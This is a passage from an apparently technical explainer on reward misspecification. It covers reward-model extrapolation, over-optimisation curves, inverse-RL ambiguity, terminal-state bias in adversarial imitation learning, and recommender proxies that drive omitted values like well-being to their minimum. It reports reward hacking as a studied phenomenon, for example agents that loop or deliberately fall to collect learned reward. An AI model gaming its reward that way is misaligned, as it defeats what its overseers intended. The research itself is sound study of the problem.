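| Answer | Words | Cites a source | Separate scores | Score from features |
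|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | yes | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| B | 300 | no | −0.55 | 3.3 |
| C | 300 | no | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| D | 100 | no | −1.10 | 1.1 |
| E | 2,000 | no | 0 | 22.0 |

The new scores put A above C, reversing the earlier order. They also put E far above everything else. The only evidence about length was that people preferred 300 words to 100, and the model extended that preference linearly to 2,000 words.

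Silence can also concern a single feature. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons determine a feature's weight only if that weight affects the difference in score between the compared answers. If E also reveals somebody's home address, and none of the compared answers do, the data contain no evidence about the weight on revealing addresses. A penalty on the size of the weights would set that weight to zero, so revealing the address would neither raise nor lower E's score.

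A large network starts reward training with weights it learned from a vast amount of text, rather than with weights of zero. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training pairs of reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, starting one from Meta's language model Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. As answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". With about 77,000 preferences, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing.

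It took roughly 100,000 preferences to reduce the difference between these two starting models. The same number did not close the gap between either of them and a third, Qwen. More preferences helped, which suggests that the starting model has most influence where the comparisons contain little evidence. An engineer who chooses a starting model for its performance may therefore also be choosing some of the values that the reward model applies to outcomes nobody compared.

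Features can also carry over accidental patterns from the comparisons. In their study of whole vocabularies, Christian and colleagues found words for minority groups among the lowest-scoring answers. They think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If so, the reward model gives the word alone a low score by extrapolating from answers that people rejected for other reasons.

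### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Engineers usually test a reward model on *held-out* comparisons, kept out of the training data, and count how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. These pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so they test the same kind of gap between scores. In the five-outcome example, further comparisons of A with B and of C with D could confirm both gaps perfectly even if the gap between A and C was wrong by 100 points.

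Held-out accuracy is also an average over typical answers, whereas a system that optimises the score looks for the highest-scoring answer. In *best-of-n sampling*, for example, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than every good answer. Such answers appear in about 0.2% of held-out pairs, so they barely affect accuracy. But best-of-n sampling will select one about 1% of the time with n = 10, 63% of the time with n = 1,000, and almost always with n = 10,000.

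Liu and colleagues make the same point about training. A policy trained on the score will start to produce answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, and a reward model that predicts well on the old answers may not predict well on the new ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard reward model provides no measure of its uncertainty, so nothing in the scores shows that E's 22 is less well founded than A's 4.4.

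Some recent results show the mismatch in practice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that on validation tasks, reward models that reason in writing before they judge consistently beat those that answer directly, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) designed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to the errors most likely to mislead training. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

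### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. An experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), established how to measure it in language models. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

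The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gain in gold score is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

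where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the first formula, the gain is greatest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

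Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true score on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. They use answer length as an example. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better from data in which they were, and the policy then produces answers so long that this is no longer true.

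Later work found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and finds that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for language models trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

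Aouad and colleagues measured how much it helps to collect more human feedback. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, so each further improvement required many times more comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

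How soon the decline begins depends on which answers have the wrong scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a small example in which every quantity can be calculated exactly. The true reward starts at 0.31. When the proxy overrates bad answers that are initially rare, optimisation raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. If the proxy instead overrates an answer that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

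Shang and colleagues prove a related result for *policy gradient* methods, which make answers more probable if they score above the policy's current average. Wrong scores have almost no effect over a given period of training if the answers are improbable enough. However, the probability threshold in their proof shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an overrated answer can be harmless in a short run but dominate a long one. Scores that are too low are usually less dangerous, since an answer that scores below the starting average generally doesn't become more probable. Training may then miss a good answer, which is serious mainly if that answer was the best one available. Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with one prompt, though their experiments with language models support some of the practical lessons.

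The effect of a zero score on training depends on how the policy's other outcomes score. Suppose the reward model gives zero to E, an outcome nobody compared. If the policy already averages 2, training will tend to avoid E, and a mistaken zero does little damage unless E was excellent. If the policy averages −1, training will tend to favor E.

### When extrapolation is right

To be of much use, a reward model must score answers that nobody compared, because nearly every answer a chatbot writes is new. Learning from comparisons makes sense only if judgements about some answers carry over to others, and they often do. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, none of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, yet choosing answers by their proxy scores raised the gold score, because the network had learned something general about good answers. Their mathematical model leaves out this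 extrapolation. It assigns an average expected value to any response that nobody compared, so picking one brings no gain.

The rising part of every over-optimisation curve is evidence of the same thing, since the policy is being rewarded there for answers that no one compared. Held-out tests also have some predictive value. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test set for reward models, found that accuracy on the set strongly predicts performance in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. This difference fits what Gao and colleagues observed, that best-of-n sampling searches close to the original model's answers, where the reward model has to extrapolate least.

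Good and bad extrapolations can come from the same weights. Suppose raters later compare B with D, which differ only in length, and choose B 90% of the time. The model with separate scores predicted 63%, while the model with features predicted exactly 90%. But the same weight on length also gave 22 points to E, a 2,000-word answer. The second model's success on B and D is a reason to trust it about other answers of 100 to 300 words, but a much weaker reason to trust it about E.

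The score a reward model gives to an outcome nobody compared matters more the harder the system optimises. A reward model used to choose between four ordinary drafts mostly has to rank answers similar to ones people have seen, but if the same model is the target of a long training run, its scores have to be accurate for whatever answers score highest, including kinds nobody had thought to compare.

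One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Raters can then compare answers such as E once the policy has begun to produce them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. A second round would add 0.69βd, and a third another 0.41βd.

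## The terminal state in learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of somebody doing a task, such as steering a robot arm. A program that learns from it has to give some value to whatever comes after the recording ends. A popular family of methods set that value to zero, usually implicitly. Some of the agents trained this way hovered near the goal without reaching it, and others ended the task as early as they could.

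### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from recordings of a policy's behaviour, by looking for a reward under which that policy would be the best one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote an early paper on the problem, wanted such a reward both as a possible model of how people and animals learn and as a way to train a program to behave well in the same domain, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

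The main difficulty is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this "degeneracy". One such function is zero everywhere. Under it, all policies earn the same total reward, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function fits exactly when the demonstrated action leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. With zero reward, every state is worth zero, so this condition always holds.

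A much harsher reward fits the demonstrations just as well. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse RL* that the demonstrator is always optimal under a reward that gives 0 to its own actions and −1 to all others. So the same recordings fit both a reward that treats everything the demonstrator left undone as neutral and one that treats it as off-limits.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it tends towards the off-limits default. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from groups of imperfect demonstrators, makes this tendency explicit by requiring that any action none of them took in a given state be worth less than that state's value by at least a fixed margin.

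Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose a reward function pays a courier 10 points per delivery. Now add 5 points whenever the courier enters the post office and subtract 5 on leaving. The two changes cancel, so the best route stays the same. The general form of this change is *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, and γ is the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, under the standard model of a noisy expert, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping, however rich the data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend this to infinitely many states and actions, where behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined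 on any set of situations that the expert reaches with probability zero.

### Places the demonstrator never went

Suppose the courier passes the open gate of a garden every day and never goes in, and a nearby island has no bridge or ferry. The recordings show the courier in neither place. They contain some evidence about the garden, because the courier could have cut through it and didn't, but none about the island, which the courier couldn't reach.

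Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this distinction precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If the courier always acts optimally, the reward on the island can take any value, while the reward in the garden can vary greatly as long as going in doesn't become a better choice than staying on the street. This limits only the total reward for going in, so a garden worth 1,000 points still fits the recordings if stepping through the gate carries a large enough penalty to cancel them.

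Avoiding the garden shows that it ranks below the alternative, but it also puts no limit on how much worse the garden might be. An optimal courier would avoid it whether the path through it was a minute slower or there was a dangerous dog there.

The frequency of mistakes can reveal the size of the gap. In the noisy model of choice described earlier, where the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, a courier who enters the garden on one trip in 1,000 values it about 6.9 points below the street. Such a courier eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data, the only places whose values stay unconstrained for lack of visits are the unreachable ones, as Skalse and colleagues prove. Real datasets are finite. If the courier never enters the garden in 100 trips, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the gap is at least 3.5 points, but it could be 4 or 4,000.

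Recordings also leave the reward partly undetermined when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the courier takes an icy shortcut on which one trip in ten ends in a fall. If the reward can depend on how a step turns out, the recordings constrain only its average. A reward of 2 for arriving and −8 for falling averages 1, and so does a reward of 1 for either outcome. In colder weather, when half the trips end in a fall, the shortcut is worth −3 under the first reward but still 1 under the second.

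None of this matters if the learner only has to repeat the courier's route under the same conditions. As Lazzati and colleagues note, an agent that is optimal under any fitting reward stays inside the region the expert visited, so it never has to make choices elsewhere. But people often want a reward function because conditions will change. If the street closes, the agent must compare the garden with other detours, and the recordings barely constrain that comparison. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward may be essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Demonstrations from several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a learned reward transfers if actions have sufficiently different effects in those environments, even if the reward is still not fully determined.

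### Features and priors

*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning uses the noisy model and often represents the reward as a weighted sum of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse this version and mention hand-designed terms and the internal representations of a pretrained network as possible features. Training adjusts the weights until each feature has the same average on the agent's trajectories as on the expert's.

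Suppose "walking on grass" is one of the features. If the agent starts out spending 30% of its steps on grass and the courier spends none, training lowers the weight on grass. This lowers the score of the garden and every other lawn, including any on the island. The agent in this model gives every action some probability, so its time on grass never reaches exactly zero, and the weight would keep falling until it reached the engineer's limit or training ended. How bad grass is judged to be therefore depends on a technical setting, although the courier's behaviour does show that it is bad. The recordings contain no evidence about features found only on the island, such as its lighthouse, just as no compared answer revealed the home address. The weights on such features typically stay at zero.

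*Bayesian* versions start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to reward functions before any evidence, and update it to a posterior according to how well each function predicts the recordings. Every value of the island predicts them equally well, so if the prior treats the island's value as independent of the values of other places, the recordings leave its probabilities unchanged. For the garden, the recordings make high values improbable, but the prior still determines how much probability goes to "slightly worse" and how much to "disastrous". If the prior is centred on zero, a program that maximises expected reward assigns the island a value of zero, just as the maximum-entropy program does for the lighthouse. A pessimistic rule could make the program avoid the island, even with the same posterior.

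Other methods fill the gap differently. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out every reward that fits a given policy and can select *sparse* ones, which are zero in most places. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) deliberately make the reward default to zero in unfamiliar states. They first train a policy to copy the demonstrations. The reward for an action is then proportional to the logarithm of its probability under this policy divided by its probability under random choice.

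With four actions, one that the copied policy takes 90% of the time gets a reward of ln(0.90/0.25) = 1.28, while one it takes 3.3% of the time gets about −2.0. Scherer and colleagues use a network whose choices become random far from the data, so the ratio there is 1 and the reward is 0. An action in an unfamiliar state therefore gets less reward than the right action in a familiar state, but more than a mistake there. The method reached success rates of at least 90% on five of six simulated manipulation tasks, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of the zero reward.

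### Zero after the end of an episode

*Adversarial imitation learning* trains two programs against each other. One is the agent. The other is a *discriminator*, which looks at a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that they came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent earns more reward for steps with a high D, and engineers keep retraining the discriminator as the agent improves. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. Two reward formulas are common:

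- −log(1 − D), which is never negative
- log D, which is never positive

Both increase with D, so both seem to encourage imitation. Their effects differ when an *episode*, one attempt at the task, can end early because a robot falls over or reaches its goal. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that GAIL and several methods based on it implicitly gave zero reward to everything after the episode ended.

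Zero is a reasonable reward for the terminal state when an engineer writes the whole reward function by hand, because the engineer can set the other rewards relative to it. A learned reward has no such reference point. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. If the task can end and the reward afterwards stays fixed at zero, a positive constant gives the agent extra reward for each additional step, and a negative one penalizes it for each one.

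Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states: 1, 2 and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For each step, the best possible discriminator sets D to the step's share of the expert's behaviour divided by the sum of its shares in the expert's and the agent's behaviour.

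| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | Reward, −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are:

- Expert's path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- Looping path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The discriminator correctly gives the backward step no reward, but the loop still earns more in total than the expert's path because the agent goes from 1 to 2 twice and collects the reward each time. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards in base-10 logarithms, which shrinks both totals by the same factor.) With these rewards, the expert's path would earn more only at a discount factor below about 0.73, far lower than the values engineers normally use.

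An agent that never finished would do better still, with a total reward of 34.8. Retraining the discriminator would not stop the looping in practice. However often the agent loops, half of its steps go from state 1 to state 2, as half of the expert's do, so the reward for that step stays at 0.69. The reward for finishing rises as the agent finishes less often, but only with the logarithm of the number of loops.

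With log D, the problem reverses. If a hopping robot that should stay upright for 100 steps imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 throughout and the robot gets −0.69 at every step, for a discounted total of −43.9. If it instead hops four times and then throws itself down, and the discriminator outputs only 0.01 for the fall, the reward for the fall is −4.6 before discounting. The discounted total is still only −7.2, because the robot gets no more negative rewards after the fall.

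### A learned reward for the terminal state

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the discriminator score the end of an episode as well. When an episode finishes, the agent enters an extra *terminal state* and stays there. The program adds this state to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, with a marker that distinguishes it from ordinary states. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert ends episodes. The final step is now worth its own reward plus the discounted sum of the learned terminal reward at all later steps.

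In the three-state example, suppose the terminal state earns 0.69 per step, the value when D is 0.5, and the other rewards stay the same. The expert's path then earns 69.7 and the looping path 69.0, because the loop delays the terminal reward by two steps. Any terminal reward above about 0.34 per step makes the expert's path better. For the hopping robot, the terminal state would appear in the agent's recordings but not in the expert's. The discriminator would therefore give it a low D, and the agent could no longer escape negative rewards by falling.

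Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much of an agent's apparent skill can come from the old default. They trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every step, so the reward was a constant 0.69 per step until the robot fell. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

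The paper also reports tests on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the positive reward and no terminal state, the agent failed completely, whereas with the repaired method it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The paper's other main result, a roughly tenfold cut in the practice needed, comes from a separate change that lets the agent reuse old experience.

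Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the repair on a larger scale in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents with different settings. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length, and longer episodes generally meant better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the alternatives when there was no terminal state. Its advantage disappeared once they added the terminal state, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from a bonus for surviving. They call an explicit terminal state "crucial" when episodes vary in length.

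*LS-IQ* (2023) found the same default in IQ-Learn, a newer algorithm that infers rewards without a separate discriminator. The paper replaced the terminal state's value of zero with the discounted value of staying in that state forever.

### Several ways to end

Using a single terminal state is a weakness when an episode can end in either success or failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) gives the example of a robot that breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up. The terminal state in Kostrikov and colleagues' design doesn't record how the episode ended, and the expert's episodes end too, so the discriminator learns that ending is good. At 0.69 per step, the terminal state would be worth nearly 69 points, and the reward lost on a wrong last step is small by comparison.

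Jena and colleagues propose a different reward, log D − log(1 − D), which they call "neutral" because it can be positive or negative. An earlier method called AIRL already used the same formula. If expert steps earn R and other steps earn −R, each backward step in a loop cancels what the agent gained by going forward, so looping never beats finishing. They compared the rewards in small grid worlds, with these success rates:

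| Task | What ends the episode | Positive | Negative | Learned terminal reward | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | the goal | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door | any of four doors | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue | the blue door | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Reach a goal across a room | the goal or lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

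As the objection predicts, the learned terminal reward did worst, by a wide margin, where the agent could end the episode at any of four doors. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, and that version could not reuse old experience. With only three training runs per result, the neutral reward's lead over the negative one is also often too small to mean much.

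The neutral formula also leaves the reward after the end at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, most rewards are negative, so the agent learns to end episodes early before it learns to imitate. The results in Wang's *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) fit this warning. On three simulated walking and hopping tasks, where falling ends the episode, the neutral reward scored almost zero, while the positive reward matched the expert. On HalfCheetah, a running task with episodes of fixed length, all eight formulas Wang tried scored between 1.09 and 1.11 times the expert's level.

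The neutral reward formula and the terminal state can be combined. When Orsini and colleagues included the terminal state, the neutral formula did best in every environment where the demonstrations came from a trained program, while the positive formula did best with human demonstrations.

Another option is to give every episode the same length. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, includes the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", and the library's paper, *imitation* (2022), adds that such environments have confounded earlier evaluations. Fixed lengths slow training because the agent spends time in situations where its actions no longer matter. A robot that falls has to lie on the floor until the episode ends, but the discriminator scores those steps like any others.

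## A recommender whose objective leaves things out

Engineers often leave something people value out of an objective because they have no good way to measure it. A company that recommends posts can count its advertising revenue to the cent, but it would struggle to measure its users' well-being. If the objective omits well-being, any change in well-being counts as zero, which is the neutral default. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows why, when everything people value draws on the same limited resources, the recommender can't be expected to leave well-being roughly where it was.

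The example has four numerical attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People's utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. Because of the squaring, each increase in an attribute uses more of the 100 than the last. Going from 3 to 4 uses 7, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13. The designers' objective, called the proxy, is the sum of only revenue and engagement.

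Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the platform starts with posts in chronological order, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell associate with high diversity and well-being. The table shows one way the attributes could change as the system raises the proxy.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
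| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first uses the 10 spare units of budget, then starts taking budget from diversity and well-being. At first this raises utility, because a point of revenue uses little of the budget at that level and a point of diversity uses a lot. Utility reaches 20, the highest the budget allows, but the proxy is still rising, so the system continues. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes the last 2 points of diversity and well-being, which leaves people worse off than they were with the chronological feed.

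The curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues measured for learned reward models, but this proxy scores revenue and engagement correctly, and its only error is omitting the other attributes. Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't help, since every pair ends at 14.1. An objective that omits only one attribute also ends below the starting point, at 17.3.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

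Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases continuously with each attribute it includes. If optimising the proxy brings the world to a stable final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

Suppose the final state still had some diversity, as in the row with revenue at 7 and diversity at 1. Lowering diversity to zero would free one unit of budget, enough to raise revenue from 7 to 7.07. That would increase the proxy, so the earlier state did not maximize it. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute above its minimum.

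In the recommender, every unit of diversity uses up budget that could go to revenue, so a system that gives diversity zero weight can score higher by removing it. Zero weight did not have this effect in the reward model with no evidence about home addresses, because nothing else in that model's score depended on the address.

The theorem doesn't show that people end up worse off. If the platform had started with 3 points of everything, utility would have started at 12, and the same final state would have been an improvement.

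### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, whatever level of utility we pick, a large enough change in any direction must either exceed the budget or push utility below that level. (Mathematically, the set of states that are within budget and have at least that much utility must be *compact*.) This condition tends to hold when each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of budget as it grows. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, fully optimising any proxy that omits attributes takes utility below the chosen level.

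In the recommender, the floor at zero limits the damage. An example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows the effect of a lower floor. People's utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below zero, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty can fall to −100, the system lowers it to −100, which raises happiness only to 4.32. Utility drops from 4.25 to about −95.7.

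Neth, a philosopher, objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm when the floor is high. For example, starting from 2 points each of happiness and beauty, with the floor at zero, optimising happiness raises utility from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it isn't met whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do harm in such a world too.

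Neth instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Combined with the first theorem, this guarantees that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they are now. The recommender meets the condition from its original starting point, since no state without diversity has a utility above 17.3. But harm can also occur when the condition fails. If the recommender starts with 4 points of each attribute, utility is 16, which some states without diversity exceed, yet optimising revenue and engagement still lowers it to 14.1.

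These results describe only where optimisation ends. As Neth points out, working out how soon utility starts to fall would require more assumptions about the path optimisation takes.

### Freezing, switching off and updating

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several remedies, the simplest of which is to freeze whatever the objective omits. Holding diversity and well-being at 6 each uses 72 units of the budget and leaves 28 for revenue and engagement, which rise to 3.74 each. Utility is then 19.5, and every gain in the proxy raises utility by the same amount.

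Freezing forbids any change to an omitted attribute, including good changes. Reaching 20 would require giving up a point of diversity and a point of well-being. Freezing is also difficult in practice, because the system has to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Penalties for changing the world try to avoid this problem by discouraging change in general.

Another remedy is to let people intervene at regular intervals, either to replace the objective or to switch the system off. Suppose they know only that the system will raise the proxy, and they want the best guarantee they can get. The system might gain 0.01 points of revenue per minute while destroying 100 points of diversity, and for any running time, some rate of destruction would leave people worse off. Only switching the system off at once guarantees that they lose nothing, so people this pessimistic would never let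 it run, and their gain would be exactly zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and add an assumption that the system is *efficient*. It may still sacrifice diversity, but only as far as it needs to for its gains in revenue or engagement. People can then guarantee an improvement by choosing the right attributes for the present state. The choice depends on each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility it brings per extra unit of budget. In the recommender, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value:

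- revenue and engagement at 3: 1/6, or about 0.17
- diversity and well-being at 6: 1/12, or about 0.08

Moving a little budget from diversity to revenue therefore gains about twice as much utility as it loses. The designers' original objective was right at the start, but it stops being right when all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. If the system has already reached the row with revenue at 6, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, and people should put those two in the objective instead.

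The guarantee holds only while the system moves slowly compared with the time between updates, and it can stop holding before the system reaches the best state. A system that took only from diversity would reach 4.62 points each of revenue, engagement and diversity, with well-being still at 6 and utility at 19.9. Those three attributes are then equally sensitive, so it is unclear which ones to include in an objective that can hold only two.

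Combining updates with freezing removes this last gap. In each round, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the other two stay fixed. In the first round, the system trades diversity against revenue until both are 5.24, which raises utility from 18 to 19.49. In the second, it trades well-being against engagement until both are 4.74, which raises utility to 19.97. Two more rounds even out the remaining differences and bring utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges on the best state under their assumptions. They assume, among other things, that returns diminish and that people can keep changing the objective without interference from the system.

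Neth's main criticism of updating is that it requires people to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state, including attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. Anyone who knew that much could have written the full objective. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping whenever things are getting worse overall and then looking for a better proxy. This rule would stop the recommender just after utility reached 20. But people would have to notice the decline, and a fall in community well-being might show up only months later or have some other cause.

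### Objectives that include every attribute

Neth also objects that omitting an attribute is only one way for an objective to go wrong. Besides this "subset proxy", Neth describes two other faulty objectives. One includes all the right attributes but combines them wrongly, for instance by adding them up when some matter more than others. The other measures something different that has tended to accompany what people want, as a step count does with health. The first theorem extends to this second kind, because its proof doesn't use the assumption that people value the attributes in the proxy. If steps and health compete for the same resources, optimising steps drives health to its minimum, and the correlation that made the step count useful disappears.

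Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine objectives that include everything people value but combine it wrongly. They assume that the system's objective increases with every attribute people value, but may trade them off at any rate. Full optimisation then ends on the frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. They prove that, if the attributes have finite limits, any point on the frontier is the unique optimum of some objective of this kind. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent whose objective increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still end up serving as many meals as possible, whether or not customers like them.

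In the recommender, the frontier includes the state with 10 points of revenue and nothing else, where utility is 10. So an objective that rewards all four attributes could lead to a worse state than the objective that omits two of them does.

Designers who can measure every attribute have some room for error in the weights. If the objective counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as diversity and well-being, full optimisation gives a utility of 19.0, which is better than the chronological feed. The two are equal at a factor of about 2.9, and at a factor of ten, optimisation gives only 15.5. Giving any attribute a weight of zero, however, leaves people worse off than at the start.

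### One wrong value out of four

Cross and colleagues also study a simpler world with a finite number of states and no attributes. People give each state a value from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst outcome imaginable and 1 the best. Training guarantees that the system's values match people's on all but a certain share of states. They ask how small that share must be to rule out a *catastrophic* proxy, meaning one whose full optimisation always brings about the state people value least.

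In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, one for each of two approaching trains. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | People's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, and it will cause the crash.

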